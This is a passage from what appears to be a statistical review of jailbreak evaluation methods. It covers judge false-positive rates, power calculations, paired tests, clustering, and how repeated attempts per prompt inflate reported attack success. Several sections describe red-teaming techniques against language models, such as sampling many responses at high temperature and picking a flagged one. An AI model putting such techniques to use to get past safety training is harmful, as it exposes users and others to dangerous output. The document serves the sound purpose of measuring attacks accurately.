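| Llama 3.1-8B | 41 | 1 | 2% (0.4% to 13%) | 91% | 26% |

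The samples of failed attacks are tiny, but the differences are large. If Llama Guard had the same false-alarm rate (F) on DeepSeek and Llama, the chance that nine or more of their ten false alarms would fall on DeepSeek would be less than 1 in 100,000. This is much stronger evidence than the permutation test across data recipes, which was inconclusive, or the variation in human labels between models at MLCommons, which different success rates could explain.

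Mistakes by the human labellers could account for some of DeepSeek's apparent false alarms. About 90% of the attacks on it succeeded, so mislabelling only 6% of the successes as failures would have created about nine false alarms. But the same rate of mistakes should have produced a similar number for GPT-4.1-mini, which had none, and about six for Llama, which had one.

Llama Guard marked many harmless answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 as unsafe, which fits Song and colleagues' description of it, but it wrongly flagged only one of 52 failed attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama. Differences in how the models refuse may explain part of this. Llama gives short, direct refusals, while DeepSeek sometimes mixes disclaimers with harmful strategies or changes language halfway through a response.

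The GPT judge's recall appears to vary even more, from 4% to 92%, but these figures are harder to trust. In the benchmark's main results, the GPT judge counted 27% of attacks on DeepSeek, 48% on Qwen3 and 63% on Llama as successes. In the human-checked sample, it flagged only 3%, 9% and 19%. An unrepresentative sample probably doesn't explain the gap, because Llama Guard's two sets of rates agree to within ten points on every model. Song and colleagues may have used a different version of the GPT judge for the human checks, since the paper names it as GPT-4o-mini in the text and GPT-4.1-mini beside those checks.

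These labels include a real case of the opening example. Llama Guard flagged 80% of the responses from Qwen3 and 72% of those from GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of 8 points. People found success rates of 94% and 93%. Pooling the two models' labels gives a J of 0.54, so the shared correction would widen the gap to about 15 points, compared with the gap of about 1 point that people found.

The same question arises when researchers compare attacks on a single model. In the study of image jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues rightly ask whether the judge's error differs between the conditions being compared, rather than whether the judge is accurate on average. Switching from the judge to human labels raised the success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another, changing the gap between them by 10.6 points. The changes didn't reverse any of the study's main orderings, and with about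 60 labels per condition, some may be due to chance.

### What sharing saves and what it risks

Pooling the human labels from both models to estimate the judge's error lowers the variance of a comparison, but it may introduce a bias that separate estimates would avoid. Suppose the judge labels 5,000 responses from each of the two models in the opening example, and people label a random 100 from each. Both true rates are 20%, so the true gap is zero. Each cell gives the average estimated gap and its 95% margin, in percentage points.

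| Method | F = 0.15 on both models | F = 0.10 on A, 0.20 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | 0 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.8 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | 0 ± 13.0 | 0 ± 13.2 |
| Separate tuned estimate | 0 ± 8.4 | 0 ± 8.4 |

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the tuned estimate would need about 12 times as many labels and judged responses to match the shared estimate's margin of error. When the error rates differ, the shared interval runs from about 8 to 13 points and almost never contains the true value.

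With 100 labels per model, the shared estimate is typically closer to the truth than the tuned one if the two values of F differ by less than about 4 points. Near that limit, the shared estimate's interval would still be misleading, because a 4-point difference in F creates a false gap of about 4 points and the stated margin is only 2.4 points.

Unfortunately, researchers need many labels to find out which column they are in. The number of failed attacks required per model, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

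(1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)]/(F₁ − F₂)²

For values of 0.10 and 0.20, this is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196 failed attacks per model. If the true success rate is 20%, finding about 200 failed attacks means labeling about 250 randomly chosen attacks per model. The MultiBreak sample had between 9 and 45 failed attacks per model, and the FAR.AI sample had between 67 and 100. Detecting a difference between values of 0.10 and 0.15, which would still create a false gap of about 5 points, would take about 680 failed attacks per model.

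### Between one estimate and many

Partial pooling is a statistical compromise. It moves each model's own estimate part of the way towards the pooled one, and further when the model has few labels. The weight on a model's own estimate is

w = τ²/[τ² + F(1 − F)/m₀]

where m₀ is the number of labelled failures from that model and τ is the standard deviation of the true F across models. If τ is 0.05 and each model has 80 labelled failures, w is 0.61. Measured values of 0.10 and 0.20 then become about 0.12 and 0.18, and the false gap in the opening example falls from 10.7 points to about 4. With 16 failures per model, w would be only 0.24.

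The difficulty is that two models are too few to estimate τ well. Studies with 20 or more target models could do so, and they also have the fewest labels per model. Chang and colleagues planned a rough version of the same idea, with separate corrections for five groups of related data recipes, but their test never triggered it.

Some of the statistical methods needed already exist. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates judges' sensitivity and specificity with a hierarchical Bayesian model that also allows for uncertainty in the human labels, but it gives each judge the same pair of rates whichever model is being judged. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which learns a single correction that must hold within many groups of responses at once. If each target model's responses formed one of those groups, the correction could account for differences between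 the models, provided each had enough labels.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. That would help if models differ mainly in how they write. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 30% of evasive answers, whichever model wrote them. A model whose failures are 29% evasive answers then has an F of 0.10, and one whose failures are 64% evasive has an F of 0.20. Researchers could pool both models' labels within each type of response and still correct both scores properly, if software can sort the responses by type without human help.

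### When the interval contains zero

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference in J between them, and an interval for each figure. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it does in biology, using one error estimate for both models is hard to defend. An interval that includes zero is necessary for sharing an estimate, but not sufficient.

One reason is that an interval that includes zero can also include large differences. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02. The error rates came from labels on about 430 questions per model, more than most jailbreak studies collect for each target model, and even that many labels did not rule out a difference of 0.25.

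A less obvious reason is that J can be identical on two models even when the judge is more lenient towards one of them. If R is 0.90 and F is 0.10 on model A, and R is 0.98 and F is 0.18 on model B, J is 0.80 on both. At a true success rate of 20% on both models, the judge again reports 26% and 34%, and the shared correction widens the 8-point gap to 10 points. Estimating J from more labels would not reveal the problem, because J is R minus F and both are 0.08 higher on model B.

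The same thing happened in Fiedler's engineering results. The interval for the difference in J includes zero, but F was 0.36 on Gemma and 0.20 on Qwen, with an interval for the difference of 0.07 to 0.25. The shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. In mathematics, R was clearly lower on Gemma than on Qwen. Comparing R and F separately would have caught both cases, and Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as J. For jailbreaks with low success rates, the difference in F is the most important one to check.

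A better test starts from the largest false gap the researchers could tolerate. To keep the false gap below 3 points in the opening example, F must differ by less than 2.8 points between the models. Even if F is the same on both, an interval narrow enough to rule out a larger difference requires labeling about 1,240 failed attacks per model, or about 1,550 attacks if they are drawn at random. With about 1,370 hand labels per model, the researchers could compare the two success rates to within 3 points without using the judge.

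Fiedler points out that justifying a shared error estimate takes labels, which offsets part of the labeling that sharing saves. Researchers can make up for the extra labeling if they use the same judge on the same models in many later evaluations. A new target model has its own values of R and F, which the earlier checks don't cover.

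## How many prompts a comparison needs: GuidedBench's 200 questions

Even with a perfect judge, two equally strong attacks can get different success rates by chance, because a study tests only some of the requests it could have used. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that 200 questions give more than 90% power to tell attacks apart, because its confidence intervals are 6.21 points wide on average and attacks typically differ by more than 10 points.

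### Where the 6.21 points come from

GuidedBench compares ten attacks on five target models. For each question, the researchers listed the items a harmful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, and a judge checked the response for each one. A response with two of four items scores 0.5, and the attack success rate is the average of these scores. Most jailbreak studies instead record only success or failure for each response.

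The researchers estimated the widths with a bootstrap, which treats the study's results as the population. For each sample size from 10 to 200, they drew 1,000 random samples of questions from these results and measured how much the success rate varied. They then averaged the widths over all the attacks.

Fractional scores vary less than yes-or-no scores, which makes the intervals narrower. Several attacks also scored close to zero, where intervals are narrow. With yes-or-no scores and the same average success rates, the average width would be about 8.3 points.

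For GuidedBench's own scores, the claim about 10-point gaps is sound. A 95% confidence interval 6.21 points wide means a standard error of about 1.6 points for each attack and 2.2 points for the difference between two attacks. A 10-point gap is 4.5 standard errors, which gives about 99% power to detect it. Attacks with higher scores have wider intervals, so comparisons between them have somewhat less power.

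But smaller gaps are common. Of the 135 pairs of attacks on the same target model in the published results, only 63 differ by more than 10 points. For a 5-point gap, the power is about 61%.

### Power for yes-or-no outcomes

With yes-or-no outcomes, the width of a confidence interval depends heavily on the success rate. With 200 questions, the interval is about 14 points wide at a success rate of 50% and 6 points wide at 5%. A 10-point gap is therefore much easier to detect between two weak attacks than between two moderately strong ones.

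Suppose each attack runs on its own random sample of n requests, and the true success rates are θ₁ and θ₂, with an average of θ̄. A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if the two rates were equal. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives

n = [1.96√(2θ̄(1 − θ̄)) + 0.84√(θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂))]² / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

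For rates of 40% and 50%, this is (1.379 + 0.588)²/0.01, or 387 requests per attack.

| True success rates | Power with 200 requests per attack | Requests per attack for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 92% | 140 |
| 20% and 30% | 64% | 293 |
| 40% and 50% | 52% | 387 |
| 5% and 10% | 48% | 434 |
| 20% and 25% | 22% | 1,093 |
| 40% and 45% | 17% | 1,532 |

With 200 requests per attack, a comparison has about a 50% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 50%. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed for the same chance of detection.

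An imperfect judge further increases the number of requests needed, even if its error rates are the same for both attacks. With the judge from the first invented study (R = 0.90, F = 0.15), a true gap of 10 points becomes a reported gap of 7.5. Telling 40% from 50% then takes about 700 requests per attack instead of 387. Telling 5% from 15% takes about 485 instead of 140, because false positives also add noise to rates that would otherwise vary little.

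Published power calculations need checking too. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents leak private information, reports that 117 results are enough to detect a difference of 11.7 points with 80% power. That figure matches the formula for comparing one sample with a fixed, known rate. For two independent samples of 117, the smallest detectable difference would be around 17 points. The study's main differences are much larger than 17 points, so the correction doesn't cast doubt on them.

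### When both attacks use the same requests

Most studies, including GuidedBench, run every attack on the same requests. Whichever attack is used, models readily answer some requests and almost never answer others. Comparing the attacks request by request removes this variation.

Suppose attack A succeeds on 100 of 200 requests and attack B on 80 of the same 200:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
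| A succeeds | 70 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 90 |

The 160 requests on which the attacks agree give no evidence about which is better. On the other 40, called the discordant pairs, A wins 30 times and B wins 10 times. If the attacks were equally strong, each would win about half of these, as in 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then have a probability of 0.002. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 50% with 40% would give a p-value of 0.04.

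This is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, uses the exact coin-toss version. With b and c as the two discordant counts, a common approximation is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The 1 is a continuity correction, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. Here χ² is 19²/40 = 9.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

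If D is the share of requests with discordant results and δ is the true gap, the number of shared requests needed for 80% power is

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² / δ²

For success rates of 40% and 50%:

| Discordant requests | Shared requests for 80% power | Power with 200 shared requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390 | 52% |
| 30% | 233 | 74% |
| 20% | 155 | 89% |

In the first row, success with one attack is independent of success with the other, so pairing doesn't help. In the last row, the comparison needs only 155 shared requests instead of 387 separate ones per attack. Researchers can estimate D from a pilot, or from earlier results if these were published for each request and not just as overall success rates.

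*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, compared prompts on the same 1,001 documents. With this paired design, it could estimate the difference between two prompts to within 1.2 to 2.4 points. The paper calls an unpaired test "both invalid and less powerful" for this design. An unpaired test wrongly assumes that the two samples are independent, and it tends to miss real differences when results are positively related.

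### Many results from few requests

Using the same requests throughout helps a paired comparison. But when estimating a single success rate, repeating requests makes the sample look larger than it is. A target model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so ten responses to one request provide less information than one response to each of ten requests.

Results that share a request, a template or another source form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With m results per cluster, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

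design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose researchers run 20 attack variants on each of 50 requests and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 results are worth about 208 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 6.8 points, compared with 3.1 if all the results were independent.

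Five variants of each of 200 requests also give 1,000 results, but their effective sample size is 556. With the original 50 requests, the effective sample size can't exceed 250 (the number of requests divided by ρ), however many variants are added.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

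The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so the formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation. The actual increase was 3.5-fold on problems held back for the test. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template samples used up much of the pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Correlations differ greatly between kinds of cluster. Programming tasks from the same software repository had a typical ρ of only about 0.03. Jailbreak researchers therefore can't borrow a value from another benchmark, but they can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on the same requests. ρ is harder to estimate when a study has few clusters. Even when Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals from ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

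Categories of harm aren't clusters in this sense if a benchmark always contains 20 requests from each, because differences between them then don't make its score vary from one sample of requests to the next. Qiu found the same with a set of competition mathematics problems. Ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed between samples, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

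Ignoring clusters can make confidence intervals far too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, intervals that accounted for shared prompts were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, a design effect of about 17.

To compare two attacks that each produced several responses per request, researchers can calculate each attack's success rate on every request and take the difference between the two rates. The sample size is then the number of requests, however many responses each attack produced per request.

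### Twenty-one comparisons among seven models

A study with many models or attacks makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with the same 250 prompts, 50 for each of five types of attack. A language model judged one response to each prompt. Success rates ranged from 17.2% for Llama-3-8B to 62.0% for Mistral-7B, and 14 of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level.

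If all seven models were equally vulnerable, 21 tests would produce about one false positive on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%. The actual chance is lower because the pairs share models, but it is still far above 5%. Niloy and Rahaman say they did not correct for this because the study was exploratory.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Applied to p-values recalculated from the published success rates, it leaves nine of the 14 pairs significant. Six of the nine involve Mistral-7B, which is clearly the most vulnerable model under this judge.

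The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and would keep 13 of the 14 pairs. It suits large searches such as *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), which made 408 comparisons. If there were no real effects, about 20 of those would have been significant by chance.

Niloy and Rahaman used the Mann–Whitney test, which for yes-or-no outcomes amounts to comparing two independent proportions. Since every model received the same prompts, McNemar's test would have been more powerful. That test requires the verdicts for individual prompts, but its result can be estimated from the success rates for each type of attack. If two models' results were related only through the type of attack, about 13 pairs of models would differ significantly after Holm's correction, and the paired test would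 recover most of the significant differences that the correction removes.

Neither procedure protects against a bad judge. The study also used a rule-based judge that looked for refusal phrases but recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successes because they contained curly ones. It reported success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of nearly six standard errors that would remain significant after any correction. The other judge reported 17.2% and 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated that judge either, and in a preliminary check a non-expert labeller found much lower harm rates than it did.

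The same study concludes that a model's size doesn't significantly predict its vulnerability, based on a rank correlation of −0.64 with a p-value of 0.12. The sample for this test is only seven models, regardless of how many prompts each one received. A rank correlation across seven models must be about 0.79 in absolute value to reach significance, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship.

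Small samples can still reveal large effects. In a test of defences on 20 prompts, a safety reminder cut the number of successful attacks on Mistral-7B from ten to two. The published totals allow three splits between prompts where the attack succeeded only without the reminder and prompts where it succeeded only with it (8 to 0, 9 to 1 or 10 to 2). The exact McNemar p-value for these splits ranges from 0.008 to 0.04. With another defence, the number of successful attacks rose from ten to twelve, and Niloy and Rahaman point out that this could easily be chance. They scored both defences with the faulty rule-based judge.

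Some studies avoid formal comparisons. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, doesn't correct for multiple comparisons across the 30 cells in its main table and treats the highlighted cells as descriptive. That is reasonable if readers also treat those cells as descriptive.

Picking the strongest of many attacks is a multiple comparison too, even without a p-value. If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, and each runs on 100 requests, the highest score will be about 39% on average. Testing the winner on new requests removes this upward bias. The strongest attack may also differ on a new target model, just as the best template changed between training runs.

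### Zero successes in 100 attempts

On well-defended models, an attack may never succeed in the whole test. If the true success rate is θ, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 attempts this is about 3%. The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A two-sided 95% interval calculated with the exact method extends slightly higher, to 3.6%.

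The FAR.AI labellers recorded a rate of zero for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, based on 100 responses from each. Either model could still have a true rate of up to about 3% on those attacks, so the labels can't show which is safer.

The bound applies to the rate at which the judge flags responses. If a judge with a recall of 0.50 flags none of 100 responses, the true success rate could be as high as 6%, because θR, the true success rate times the recall, is at most 3%. Clustering also weakens the bound. Ten attempts on each of ten requests may all fail because the requests happened to be ones that the model always refuses.

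Two models are hard to compare when attacks rarely succeed, even if both models receive the same requests. Suppose an attack fails on all 100 requests with one model and succeeds on five of the same 100 with the other. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.06, so the difference between 0% and 5% isn't significant at the 0.05 level. A sixth success would lower the p-value to 0.03.

### How much a clean result proves

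Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a test with no harmful responses should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an unsafe model with harm rate p and an acceptable one with a lower rate rp. After n independent prompts with no harmful responses, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

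For 520 prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, so a clean result makes the unsafe hypothesis about 14 times less likely relative to the acceptable one. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. To reach a chosen factor τ, a test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results for r = 0.5.

| Purpose of the test | Prompts if p = 1% | Prompts if p = 0.1% | Prompts if p = 0.01% |
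|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of missing an unsafe model below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If the harm rate is ten times lower, a test therefore needs about ten times as many prompts. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds once the rate falls below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare harms because a larger benchmark would not be feasible.

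These numbers depend on which rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, cutting the odds tenfold at p = 1% takes 255 prompts, not 458. The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent and the scoring rule is fixed.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than GuidedBench's 200. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. HarmBench's 400 requests gave 18.7%, and AdvBench's 520 gave 22.6%. Reaching 80% power in a two-sided test would require 4,670 prompts per model. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough prompts to detect a fall to 4%.

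This audit compares the benchmarks' sample sizes, not their quality. Kaur applied the same assumed harm rates to every suite, although XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure needless refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur also treated the two models' results as independent samples, so a paired analysis could have more statistical power.

Kaur's formula also covers red-teamers who adapt their prompts as they go. Suppose a full campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make an attack a good test of safety. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt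 depends on the responses to earlier ones.

Developers' reports often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce one. But the company sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. That number could be from 4 to 20 (0.2% to 1.2%). In nine such reports, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none with a measure of clustering.

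### Intervals for small evaluations

Official guidance on these questions is incomplete. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and separate the sources of variation in the results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing.

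In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many methods on evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two rates on the same items. The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of items before applying the usual formula. In the example with 30 and 10 discordant requests out of 200, it runs from 3.8 to 16.0 points, while an interval that ignores the pairing runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points.

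Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method for paired results, but Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price method had fewer false positives and better coverage in the worst cases, and that the Bayesian method became unreliable beyond about 125 items. The two studies agree that bootstrap intervals like GuidedBench's are too narrow in small samples. For paired yes-or-no results, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave correct coverage at every sample size.

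Arawjo recommends testing a single pair with mid-p, a variant of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the five-to-zero split in the earlier example, it gives a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.06. Whether a result that close to the threshold is significant depends on the test, so researchers should choose the test before they see the data. For several comparisons at once, Arawjo's software widens the intervals and applies step-by-step corrections similar to Holm's.

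All these methods treat the verdicts as correct. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on a judge's raw yes-or-no verdicts produced too many false positives even when the judge's kappa with human labels was high, although a higher kappa reduced the problem. Arawjo recommends using at least 15 human labels to correct both the estimate and its p-value. As a rule of thumb, adding a judge's verdicts to the human labels is worthwhile if ρ², the squared correlation between the two, is at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

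## Many attempts per prompt: how false positives accumulate

Sending a target model the same prompt 100 times reveals little more about an attack's average success rate than sending it a few times, because the responses are clustered by prompt. But it can greatly raise the reported rate if one success in 100 attempts is enough to count the prompt as a success, as it often is in jailbreak studies.

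The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or how often someone who tries once would get a harmful response. The any-of-K rate is the share of requests with at least one success in K attempts. It shows how many requests a persistent attacker could get answered.

The share of responses that succeed and the share of requests broken within many attempts do not determine each other. Suppose 1% of responses succeed. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker breaks about 63% of requests within 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the attacker breaks 1% of requests, however many attempts there are.

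### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity that an attack success rate estimates partly by the rule for counting several attempts. They set two conditions for comparing two such rates fairly. Conceptual coherence means the quantities the rates estimate would be worth comparing even if researchers knew them exactly. Measurement validity means each reported rate accurately measures its own quantity.

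Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from an earlier study that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival called GCG. The study generated 392 responses to each request for its own attack and used a scoring model to pick the one to be judged, but generated only one response for GCG. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the two figures provide little evidence about which attack is stronger.

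Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the new attack's tests on the same 100 requests. The attack changes only the target model's generation settings, such as its temperature, which controls how random the wording is. They collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. On the 13B model, the per-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance per attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success.

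In one experiment, 160 unmodified requests were sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses was scored as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks on the same model and requests, the best attack scored 88% with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others scored below 60%. That comparison gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. A fairer baseline would give them as many attempts as the attack they are compared with.

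The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. This part of the argument also relies on a perfect judge. Very high temperatures produce garbled text, and a judge that occasionally flags such text as a success would also raise a request's measured chance of success from almost zero to a small value. Some of the 83% may therefore be false positives.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the target model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 32% for an attack with one response per request and 64% for another with up to 25. When they allowed each attack five responses, the first attack's rate was 66% and the second's was 16%. The second attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

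### One false alarm is enough

Suppose a target model never produces a true success. The judge correctly rejects each response with probability 1 − F. If its errors are independent, it rejects all K responses with probability (1 − F)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − F)ᴷ

With F at 1% and K at 100, this is 63%. The table shows how many unbroken requests the judge would report as broken.

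| False-positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for most judges. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, checked its judge against 279 human labels and found 15 false positives among 157 non-violations, or 9.6%. At that rate, if ten attempts at a request all fail, there is a 63% chance that the judge marks at least one as a success.

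Plain refusals lower F, but false positives can still accumulate over many attempts. JADES, the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison, wrongly flagged 3.9% of failed attacks on a set without refusals. If nine out of ten failures were plain refusals and JADES correctly marked them all as failures, F would be 0.39%, and 100 failed attempts per request would still produce at least one false positive for 32% of requests.

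For a given average F, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of requests with a false success, because real errors cluster by request. If the judge flags 10% of failures on a tenth of the requests and none on the rest, F is still 1% on average, but only about 10% of requests get a false success in 100 attempts. But an attack that uses the judge's scores to guide its search can drift towards responses that the judge wrongly marks as successes. F then rises during the search, so an estimate based on its starting value may be too low.

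### A judge that is right 99% of the time

In another invented study, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of truly succeeding. The judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it is right about 99% of the time. The attack makes 100 attempts at each request.

If each response has a 0.001 chance of being a true success, and the judge flags 90% of true successes and 1% of failures, it flags a response with probability 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one flagged response is 1 − 0.98911¹⁰⁰, or 67%. The share with at least one true success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The first flagged response has a 0.0009/0.01089, or 8%, chance of being a true success.

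| Outcome for 1,000 requests | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reported as broken | 665 |
| Truly broken | 95 |
| First flagged response is a true success | 55 |

Recall has almost no effect on the reported rate here. Lowering recall from 0.90 to 0.50 would change the rate from 67% to 65%, but lowering F to 0.1% would reduce it to 17%.

### Labelling the responses that the procedure selects

A random sample of all 100,000 responses would hardly reveal this problem. People checking 200 of them would expect to find two false alarms and no true successes, and would conclude that the judge was excellent.

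Even a perfect result on such a sample is weak evidence that F is low. The FAR.AI judge produced no false positives on 100 failures from Claude Opus 4.7, but that result is compatible with an F of 3.7%. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce a false success for 98% of unbroken requests. To show that 100 attempts would do so for fewer than 5% of them, researchers would need about 5,800 labelled failures with no false positives.

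Correcting the any-of-K rate with a per-response estimate of F is just as difficult. In the invented study, correcting the reported 67% with the true F of 1% gives a true any-of-100 rate of 9.5%. An estimate of 0.9% gives 19% instead, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a negative rate.

The human-labelled sample should therefore come from the responses that the procedure selects: the first flagged response to each request, or the highest-scoring one if the attack ranks them. If people read 200 first flagged responses and confirm 17, the procedure's precision is 8.5%, with a Wilson interval from 5.4% to 13.2%. That is enough to show that most reported successes are false. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend validating the whole selection and counting procedure, because a judge that does well on single responses may fail when it chooses among many.

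Multiplying 67% by 8.5% gives 5.7%, the share of requests for which the selected response really works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applied the same scaling by precision, which put Best-of-N last on one target model. The 5.7% figure is lower than the true any-of-100 rate of 9.5% because for some requests a false positive came before the first true success, and the judge missed a few successes. Estimating the any-of-100 rate would require labels on later flagged responses and on some unflagged ones.

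The share of flagged responses that are true successes also depends on the attempt number. Suppose a fifth of requests succeed on 20% of attempts, the rest never succeed, and the judge is the same as before. When a request is first flagged on the first attempt, the flagged response is a true success 79% of the time. That share falls to 42% for requests first flagged on the tenth attempt and 9% for those first flagged on the twentieth. By then the attack has succeeded on nearly all the requests it can break, so most of the requests still unflagged can only produce false positives.

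Researchers have found the same pattern outside jailbreaking. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that repeated attempts at programming tasks produce a growing share of wrong solutions that pass the tests. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds more false passes among mathematics problems that take more attempts to pass for the first time. Jailbreak researchers could stratify their labelled sample by attempt number to see after how many attempts their results become unreliable.

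### The same 50 requests, 100 times each

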